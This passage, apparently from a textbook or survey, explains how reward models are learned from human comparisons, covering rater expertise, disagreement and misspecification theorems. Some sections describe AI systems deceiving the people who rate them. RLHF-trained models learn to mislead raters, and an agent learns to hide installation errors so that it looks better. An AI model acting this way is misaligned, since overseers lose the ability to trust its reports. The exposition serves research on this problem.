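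Using 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang and Fitzgerald found that comparisons with the replaced path were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while comparisons from before the push helped to predict corrections. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose data the learner had not seen. Neither test measures how accurately the learner weighs one feature against another. A push also reveals little about features the person wasn't attending to, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot ask about those features directly.

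## Comparisons by people who cannot judge what they compare

Choosing the better of two finished results requires no skill with a robot arm, so comparisons seem to suit people who can't demonstrate a task or correct it precisely. Developers of language models have collected comparisons from thousands of people. But someone who can't tell which result is better may still pick one, and the learner treats that choice as evidence of what they want.

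### From comparisons to a language model's reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teachers, here usually called raters, see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a number, and then trains the language model to produce responses that earn high numbers. The usual teacher model is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options:

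$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r_A - r_B)\big)}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, with $\beta$ absorbed into their scale. As with the novice's spills, the inferred reward follows from how often people make each choice. If raters pick A in a share $p$ of comparisons, the best fit is $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Each probability in the formula corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories determine every return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this known result, which explains why the method is attractive. The result assumes that raters see everything that happened and choose as the formula describes.

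### A pool of lay people and specialists

Suppose each pair contains a correct answer in plain prose and a fluent but wrong answer. Lay people pick the correct answer 30 per cent of the time, and specialists pick it 95 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the raters are lay people and the rest are specialists, raters pick the correct answer in 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 95 = 49.5 per cent of comparisons overall. A reward model whose only input is whether an answer is correct assigns correctness a value of −0.02.

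| Share of specialists | Correct answer chosen | Learned reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 30% | 49.5% | −0.02 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 70% | 75.5% | 1.13 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

The pool of lay raters and specialists looks like a single teacher with a $\beta$ of about zero, although nobody in it chooses at random. Fluent answers usually mislead the lay raters, while the specialists are nearly always right, so their choices roughly cancel out. More comparisons from the same pool would not change the estimate. To separate the two groups, the learner would have to estimate each rater's skill.

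If the reward model also tracks fluency, the result is less extreme. Suppose raters of both kinds choose the more fluent of two correct answers 80 per cent of the time, which makes fluency worth 1.39. Correctness must then be worth 1.37 to explain the even split in the first set of comparisons, whereas the specialists' choices alone would have made it worth 4.33. The language model still earns more reward by being correct, but it earns about as much by being fluent, which may be easier.

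Majority voting can help or harm, depending on who votes. If three raters come at random from the 70–30 pool, the majority picks the correct answer 49.3 per cent of the time, and larger panels do slightly worse. A fixed mix of specialists and lay people works much better. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a public dataset in which two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judge each pair. With the success rates above, such a panel would have a correct majority in 47 per cent of pairs, a wrong one in 5 per cent and a tie in the rest. If the developer leaves out the ties, the correct answer wins 91 per cent of the remaining pairs. However, this discards nearly half the data, mostly pairs on which both specialists were right and both lay people were wrong.

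### Three causes of a wrong label

A patient who takes a blood thinner asks a language model about pain relief. The first response warns against ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding, and the second recommends it. Three raters prefer the second response. One of them doesn't know that the drugs interact. Another is a pharmacist, but the rating screen left out the earlier message that mentioned the blood thinner. The third knows about the interaction and read the whole conversation, but thinks relief from severe pain is worth the risk.

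All three comparisons produce the same label, but each calls for a different response. The first should go to a rater who knows more, and in the second, the rater needs to see more of what is being compared. The third rater has made no mistake, so replacing that label with a specialist's would replace the rater's values with the specialist's.

### How lay and specialist judgments differ

One of the larger direct comparisons comes from creative writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and graduates of leading American writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The models first worked from instructions and a few examples, and later versions were further trained on an author's complete works. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) and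 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgments.

| Comparison | AI excerpt chosen by MFA readers | AI excerpt chosen by general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, likeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Specially trained AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Specially trained AI, likeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

(The shares for prompted AI follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. In a forced choice, these ratios are the square of the odds that the AI excerpt wins.)

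A reward model trained on the MFA readers' judgments of quality would lower the score of prompted AI text by 1.02, while one trained on the general readers' judgments would raise it by 0.30. If the two groups' judgments were pooled, at least 24 per cent would have to come from MFA readers for the human excerpts to win. When the AI text came from the specially trained models, the two groups agreed on which text was better and differed only in how often they chose it.

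Much of this gap may be a matter of taste. When judging the quality of prompted text, MFA readers had an agreement score of 0.41 and general readers 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary. Shared training can also produce shared taste, and the MFA readers included the writers of the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. Judging likeness to a given author's style depends more on knowledge, and general readers showed no significant preference in that comparison.

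Crowdworkers judging empathy can fail to notice that a reply is dismissive. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48 per cent of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The figure overstates how often a single crowdworker makes this mistake, because it counts a conversation even if only one of them does.

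Experts agree less often on difficult material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied how people and language models classify texts, agreement between experts fell from 93 to 60 per cent on texts that the language models also disagreed about. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell similarly. An expert's label on such a text is therefore weaker evidence than the expert's record on easy texts would suggest.

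The label "expert" can also mean little. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for those who didn't and 80.8 per cent for local student experts. The study suggests that the recruitment platform had not made clear what kind of expertise it meant. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) found that contractors the researchers had selected and trained nearly matched professional language assessors, even at scoring essays. The quality of the reward depends on whether raters can judge the pairs in front of them, and a job title or self-description is only a rough guide to that.

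### Judging by style

A rater who cannot check an answer may go by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people reported, and people gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores. The problem remains even if the developer asks raters to mark errors separately, because tone affects those marks too.

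Human and machine judges also often favoured longer answers in *Style Over Substance* (2023), expert annotators least and GPT-4 most. GPT-4's judgments gave answers with several minor factual errors an Elo rating of 1206, and short correct answers 1096. Elo is a rescaled Bradley–Terry model, and a 110-point gap means the flawed answer should win about 65 per cent of the time. Some of this preference was legitimate, because the instructions listed level of detail among the criteria. Replacing lay raters with a language model would not have removed the bias in this study, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

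Clear instructions may reduce the influence of style. NVIDIA told its raters to concentrate on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 5.9 per cent of their written justifications mentioned style and 1.4 per cent mentioned features the paper calls sycophantic, such as similarity to the prompt. These figures, which a language model counted, cover only the reasons raters wrote down. People swayed by a confident tone may not know it and are unlikely to give it as their reason.

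Training a language model on such judgments can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by 6.0 to 9.4 per cent in question answering, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 per cent in programming, but hardly improved correctness. After training, raters more often accepted wrong answers as right. Their error rate therefore depended on the language model as well as on the raters themselves, because the model had learned to produce errors that they were bad at spotting.

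### When raters disagree without being wrong

Standard reward modelling treats a dissenting label as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this assumption on the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people score each response. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. Raters were divided on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

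The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and assigned causes. The columns below show the main causes and can add up to more than 100 per cent because a pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
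| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their evidence makes it hard to dismiss a minority label as an error, but it doesn't show how common errors are. They inferred the causes from the text of each pair, which can't be used to distinguish a rater who prefers the longer answer because she can't check either one from a rater who enjoys detail. Studying disagreements also misses the errors that all raters make. Four lay raters from the earlier example would all pick the fluent wrong answer in 24 per cent of pairs and all pick the correct one in fewer than 1 per cent, so their unanimous labels would nearly always be wrong.

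In the rater-pool example, an even split produced a reward difference near zero, but real reward models produced larger differences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. It separated the two responses by 1.57 points when raters agreed and by 1.34 when they had significant preferences in opposite directions. Training Bradley–Terry models on every label instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem. A language model trained with such rewards would learn to favour one side of the dispute almost as strongly as if everybody agreed. Zhang and colleagues recognised divided pairs more accurately with a model that predicts a range of rewards for each response.

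### How NVIDIA recruits and checks specialists

NVIDIA's papers show a move towards specialist raters. About 200 annotators in the United States supplied the data for *HelpSteer* (2023), and at least two people reviewed each annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to compare answers on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to compare code, and fluency to compare answers in 13 languages other than English. These specialist categories made up 54 per cent of the dataset, and general questions made up the rest.

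Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the internet but not use language models. NVIDIA then discarded any pair for which someone had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2 points.

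Agreement in the finished dataset is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Filtering guarantees part of it, because they calculated agreement after removing outliers and contested pairs. In the predecessor dataset, agreement was 0.88 for the filtered comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues found 0.39 for the helpfulness scores when they put the contested pairs back. The two figures come from different kinds of label, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Agreement was also no higher for science or code than for general questions. This doesn't suggest that the specialists were unreliable, but it gives no evidence that they were better.

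Checks of this kind measure consistency. If five people compare two answers and only one can see the error, the filter is likely to remove that person's judgment as the outlier. The filter works only if most of the panel can judge the pair. NVIDIA's entry requirements for science and code make that more likely, but there are none for the general questions.

The firm that manages the raters may influence the labels too. Of two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, Scale AI's raters mostly gave strong preferences, while Translated's mostly hedged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently or that the prompts differed in difficulty. A learner that takes the strength of a preference literally would infer that Scale AI's raters cared more.

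Reward models trained on the new data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two public tests. The new dataset was also much larger and more varied, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using specialists. Wang and colleagues report second-hand that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hired specialists, directly or through contractors, but they don't say what share of the comparisons specialists make or how that work is checked.

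### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a specialist can judge only what is on the screen. A language model that browses the web or runs software does much of its work out of sight, and the rater may see only a log or a summary. Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees observations $\vec o$ instead of the full sequence of states $\vec s$. The rater forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about what happened and makes a Boltzmann choice between the expected returns under that belief. If observations are deterministic, and the learner assumes that the rater saw everything, then even unlimited data lead it to the return

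$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec o(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big]$$

up to a constant. This is how good the behaviour looks to the rater. Training then favours whatever looks best.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent made no attempt and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values an empty log at −1, which is better than a visible failure.

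| What the agent does | True expected reward | Expected reward as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, which is worse than doing nothing by the rater's own values. She knows what she wants, understands software and correctly compares the logs as she interprets them. A more suspicious rater would have prevented the problem, because the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 40 per cent likely.

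A rater's suspicion can also backfire. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on a detailed log that the rater dislikes reading. Suppose the installation succeeds 90 per cent of the time, success is worth 4, failure is worth −2, and the detailed log reduces the value of a success by 1. The best policy is to install quietly, which is worth 3.4, compared with 2.5 with the detailed log. The agent never learns this policy, however much or little the rater trusts an empty log. If she gives an empty log less than a 62.5 per cent chance of meaning success, the agent learns to produce the detailed log. If she trusts empty logs more than that, it learns to skip the installation, because an empty log then looks good to her and skipping avoids the risk of a visible failure.

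Lang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy looks better than the best policy because it makes the rater overestimate its performance more. In overjustification, the learned policy gives up real reward to keep the rater from underestimating it. They prove that when observations are deterministic, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

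A method that used the rater's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulations, whereas the standard method found it in none. The belief-based method failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors, so the comparisons don't show whether the rater values these two outcomes equally. The learner could assign a very high reward to success with suppressed errors and still predict every choice correctly. The example with the detailed log has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. With real people, the learner would have to infer what each rater believes about work that the rater never saw.

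### Reward or regret

A rater may also look beyond the end of a clip. The standard model for comparing two short segments of behaviour assumes that people add up the reward within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each segment departs from the best possible behaviour. For a segment $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$, with no randomness in the environment, this regret is

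$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

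To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them a delivery game with known rewards, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After exclusions they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice people made, compared with 54 per cent for the summed-reward model. When data were scarce, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with the summed-reward model, but both led to it when data were plentiful.

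The regret model assumes more of the rater, who has to know what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will be less accurate where people have less expertise. They designed the game so that the best move was often hard to find, which makes the result more impressive. But they removed people who scored poorly on questions about the task or who preferred crashing into a sheep, so we can learn little from the data about raters who misunderstand what they are watching.

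Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model also blames the reward for a rater's false beliefs. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid reappears on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it heads left. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes she does too will infer a large reward at the left edge, much as it inferred a liking for the detour from the woman who misjudged the bridge. Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a segment by

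$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n),$$

where $V$ is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, so it can attribute her choice to a high estimate at the left edge and leave the reward unchanged. They prove that this recovers a reward that matches the person's preferences if those preferences fit some reward function and the person judges each clip by one consistent picture of how it would continue. Their tests used simulated choices, and a beginner whose picture changes from clip to clip would violate the second condition.

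Getting the model wrong may matter less than this dispute suggests. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward, the learner approximates the advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. If the estimate is perfect, treating these advantages as rewards leads to the same best policies as the true reward. Estimation errors can do harm when the agent can return to an earlier state, because it would be rewarded for repeating a loop with even a small positive total. An advantage also depends on where each action leads, so it may mislead a robot in an environment where the same actions lead elsewhere.

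Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids summed reward for short segments because it doesn't match human judgments. It simulates comparisons of whole trajectories instead, which makes it harder to tell which step deserves the credit. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, on the grounds that people who watch a segment can guess how it will continue even if they don't know the best behaviour throughout.

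For many comparisons of language-model responses, it makes no difference whether raters' preferences are modeled with regret or summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of whether training can make raters follow a given preference model, points out that the two give the same probabilities when both segments start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there, but two excerpts from an agent's unfinished work do not. A rater who prefers one excerpt may be expressing what they value, what they expect to happen next, or both.

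## How large the error in the reward can become

No teacher model will describe a real person exactly, so it matters how much a slight error in the model can change the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification may be manageable if a slight error in the model causes only a slight error in the reward. If it can cause a large one, they think the problem may be practically insurmountable.

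Two groups have proved theorems about how large the error in the reward can become, and they drew opposite conclusions. Hong and colleagues are optimistic that better models of people will lead to better rewards, provided certain conditions hold. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is highly sensitive to even mild misspecification. The theorems are compatible because the two groups measure error differently and allow for different sets of rewards.

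### Measuring the mismatch and the error

Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch between the teacher's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the policies match, and it grows when the teacher often does things that have a low probability under the model. For the woman who thought the bridge failed half the time, the model predicted a detour on 8 per cent of trips, but she took one on 88 per cent, which gives a divergence of 1.92. If she had put the risk at 6 per cent instead of the true 5, the divergence would have been 0.0004.

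Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. They don't bound the loss in a robot's performance, because in some environments even a small difference between two rewards would lead to a large difference in performance.

Squared distance can be a poor measure of harm. For the novice who spilled the coffee, the inferred values of 0.135 and 0.98 led the robot to choose the wrong path, and their squared distance from the true values is 0.75. Two equal values of 0.135 would have done no harm, yet their squared distance is twice as large. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same objection in general terms. Doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. Two tiny rewards can be very close together and still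 rank all policies in opposite orders.

They use a distance called STARC instead, which compares rewards by how they rank policies. The calculation has three steps. First, it replaces each reward by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action, neither of which affects the ranking. Next, it divides the result by its length, which removes differences of scale. Finally, it takes half the distance between the two standardised rewards $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$:

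$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat R_1 - \hat R_2 \rVert_2.$$

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from every other reward. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between unrelated, roughly perpendicular rewards, but their formula gives 0.71 for these. If the novice's two aims are separate choices of equal weight, the harmful pair of values is at a distance of 0.32 from the true reward, and the harmless pair is at a distance of 0.

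The STARC distance also bounds how much a robot can lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as its current one. The largest possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. A large distance therefore always means that some such switch would cause a large loss, but the robot may never make that switch. Two rewards can also be far apart and still have the same best policy.

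### Which mistakes leave the best policy intact

In 2023, before they used a distance to measure the error in the reward, Skalse and Abate asked when a misspecified model of the teacher does no damage. They assumed that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward under which its model reproduces the teacher's policy exactly. They then tested whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies the same way.

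The optimality model tolerates no misspecification by either test. If a teacher goes over the laptop instead of round it in one run out of a hundred, a learner that treats every observed action as optimal infers that both routes are equally good. Even with a perfect teacher, this learner could not tell how the inferior policies compare with one another.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. Suppose the learner sees how often the teacher takes each action, and every action has some positive probability. It can always explain these frequencies exactly, by setting

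$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi^*(a \mid s), \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The second equation is the Bellman equation rearranged, so $Q$ gives the true values of actions under the reward $r$. The action with the highest value is the one the teacher took most often, so a robot that optimises this reward takes that action in every state. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward gives the right optimal policies exactly when the teacher's most frequent action in every state is the best one. If several actions are equally good, the teacher must take them equally often. The teacher's errors can otherwise follow any pattern.

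The novice who spilled on 40 per cent of runs satisfied this condition and still misled the robot, because the demonstrations never included a choice between a short path with spills and a long one without. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the teacher acted. Skalse and Abate also show that, even if the model of the teacher is correct, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward yields the best policies after a change in the dynamics or the discount factor. Changing the starting point does not cause this problem.

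A learner can recover the full ranking of policies only if the teacher is Boltzmann-rational and the learner's model of the teacher is wrong about nothing except $\beta$. Suppose a robot can carry coffee round a laptop, behind it or over it, and these routes are worth 2, 1 and 0. The teacher takes them on 60, 10 and 30 per cent of runs. A learner with $\beta = 1$ correctly infers that going round is best, but also infers that going over is worth 1.10 more than going behind. If the robot can't go round, it will therefore carry the coffee over the laptop, even though going behind is better.

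Much smaller departures also change the ranking. Suppose the teacher takes the three routes on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of runs. The routes are in the right order, and the frequencies are close to the 67, 24 and 9 per cent expected from a teacher with $\beta = 1$. Under the true values, always going behind the laptop is exactly as good as tossing a coin between the best and worst routes. The inferred values, relative to the worst route, are 1.10 for going behind and 0.90 for the coin toss. This difference would hardly matter in a robot, but it is enough to fail the strict test.

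The maximum causal entropy model also gives the right ranking when its only error is the weight on randomness, but not when it is wrong in any other way. Under this model, the teacher's most frequent action may not be the best one. Suppose one turning leads to a single outcome worth 1 and another leads to ten outcomes worth 0 each. A teacher who values randomness with a weight of 1 takes the second turning 79 per cent of the time, because it leaves more outcomes to choose from. A learner that treats this teacher as Boltzmann-rational wrongly infers that the second turning is better.

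Skalse and Abate used the STARC distance to describe tolerable errors as well as harmless ones. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true reward exactly when the teacher acts like a Boltzmann-rational person pursuing some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The teacher's mistakes must therefore look like the pursuit of a slightly different goal, as they do in Beliaev and Pedarsani's model, where each demonstrator acts on a reward with a small deviation. A systematic mistake may also look like the pursuit of a different reward, but that reward can be far from the true one.

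### A nearly correct model can still give the wrong reward

Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem relies on the difference between how often something happens and how well it fits a probability curve. Suppose the teacher chooses how far from the laptop the mug passes, between 0 and 1 metre. The learner considers two rewards, one that adds 3 units per metre of distance and one that subtracts 3. The second is correct, because the teacher likes her coffee within reach. She is almost perfectly Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, but in one run in a thousand she chooses a distance within a twentieth of a millimetre of 90 centimetres. She would not have this habit if she wanted the mug far away.

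The learner's model leaves out the habit, and its only data is one run, at 90 centimetres. Under that model, the probability density there is 2.3 per metre if she wants the mug far away and 0.2 if she wants it close, so the run favours the wrong reward by 11 to 1. Her real density there is 10.2 per metre, because the habit concentrates a probability of one in a thousand within a tenth of a millimetre. If the model included the habit, the same run would favour the right reward by more than 4 to 1.

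The KL divergence between her policy and the model is only 0.003. Making the habit ten times rarer and the band ten times narrower would divide the divergence by about ten and leave the learner's mistake unchanged. Hong and colleagues prove that such a teacher exists for any problem with continuous actions, any recorded data and any positive limit on the divergence. This teacher's probability density is highest at the recorded actions.

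The theorem also states that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. This is false if the inferred reward is in the middle of the range, but the argument still shows that the unsquared error is at least half the largest distance between candidates.

Hong and colleagues point out that real teachers are unlikely to be like this. In their proof, they choose the teacher after seeing the data and put the odd habit exactly where the recorded actions are. In the example, 999 of 1,000 runs look quite different, with an average distance of 28 centimetres. Two more runs at that distance would reduce the odds in favour of the wrong reward from 11:1 to about 0.8:1.

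### When the error stays in proportion

The optimistic theorem adds an assumption, strong log-concavity, which rules out such sudden jumps in probability. If we plot the log-probability of an action against the reward weights $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount $c$. Hong and colleagues then prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

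where $\tilde\theta$ contains the inferred weights and $\theta^*$ the true ones. The average on the left is over the datasets that the teacher might produce, and the one on the right is over the states that the teacher visits. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the distance requires a quarter of the divergence.

With unlimited data, this follows from a short argument. Under the assumed model, the KL divergence is exactly how much worse the true reward fits the teacher's behaviour than a perfect description would. The inferred reward fits better than the true one but no better than a perfect description, so the two rewards differ in fit by at most the divergence. Because the fit, as a function of the reward, has curvature of at least $c$, a reward that fits almost as well as the inferred one must be close to it. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity for both the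 real and the assumed policy, but this argument needs it only for the assumed one, which the designer can inspect.

The bridge example shows how much depends on $c$. The only unknown is how much the woman likes the detour for its own sake, and the true value is zero. The table compares the learner's actual error with the largest error the theorem allows, which is the square root of the bound.

| Her belief about the bridge | Actual error | Bound if the learner considers likings from 0 to 5 | Bound if it considers −10 to 10 |
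|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 6% of the time | 0.1 | 0.10 | 14 |
| Fails 50% of the time | 4.5 | 7.4 | about 1,000 |

The bound is almost exact for a small mistake and a narrow range of rewards, but it is useless for the wider range. If she disliked the detour by 10 units, she would almost never take it, and a slightly stronger dislike would barely change her behaviour, so the curve is nearly flat there and $c$ is tiny. Over an unlimited range, $c$ would be zero and there would be no bound.

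Log-concavity can also fail in simple problems. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a three-by-three grid, the value of going up from the centre is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is the best action when $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A teacher at the centre acts the same way whether $\theta$ is 1 or 9, so the curve has two equally high peaks. A slight mismatch could then move the learner's estimate from one peak to the other, an error of 8.

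For teachers with false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the greatest total difference between the believed and assumed transition probabilities for any action. For short-sighted teachers, the difference between the assumed discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and the teacher's discount factor $\gamma^*$ replaces $\Delta_P$, and the denominator becomes $(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)$.

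These bounds show that the divergence goes to zero as the teacher's bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a total difference in probability of 0.001 gives a bound of 75. The woman's gross misjudgment of the bridge produced a divergence of less than 2.

### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Hong and colleagues tested how reward error relates to model error on problems with one unknown number. In the first problem, a simulated teacher crossed an eight-by-four grid containing lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a different direction from the one the teacher chose. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

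Some of the simulated teachers underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The error in the reward grew with either bias, but less than in proportion to the divergence. A false belief about the dynamics led to a larger error in one of the three layouts than in the other two. It also changed the teacher's behaviour more there, so the divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did.

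The second test used *Lunar Lander*, the game in which Reddy and colleagues had studied people's beliefs about physics. The unknown number was the landing pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had stopped training too early. In both cases the error again rose less than proportionally.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The policy didn't account properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the human policy. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model came closer to the human policy. They found the same relationship when they kept the near-optimal model and varied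 the pilot instead.

These results make sudden large errors seem less likely in ordinary problems, but the tests were favourable. The learner had to infer only one number within a limited range, so the error could never be very large, and there was no other feature to which it could wrongly attribute the behaviour. In the main human test, the last model in the series was the human policy itself, so the error was bound to be small at the end, but its steady fall before then is informative. That policy was also trained to imitate the combined flights of ten people, so the test shows little about how well the relationship holds for a single beginner.

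### Small mistakes about discounting or dynamics

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change the best policy. They presumed that if the mistake was small, the inferred reward would still rank policies similarly. Their 2024 analysis shows that this is not guaranteed. However small the mistake, some pairs of true and inferred rewards are at least 0.5 apart by the STARC distance. This holds for the optimality, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. For a wrong discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

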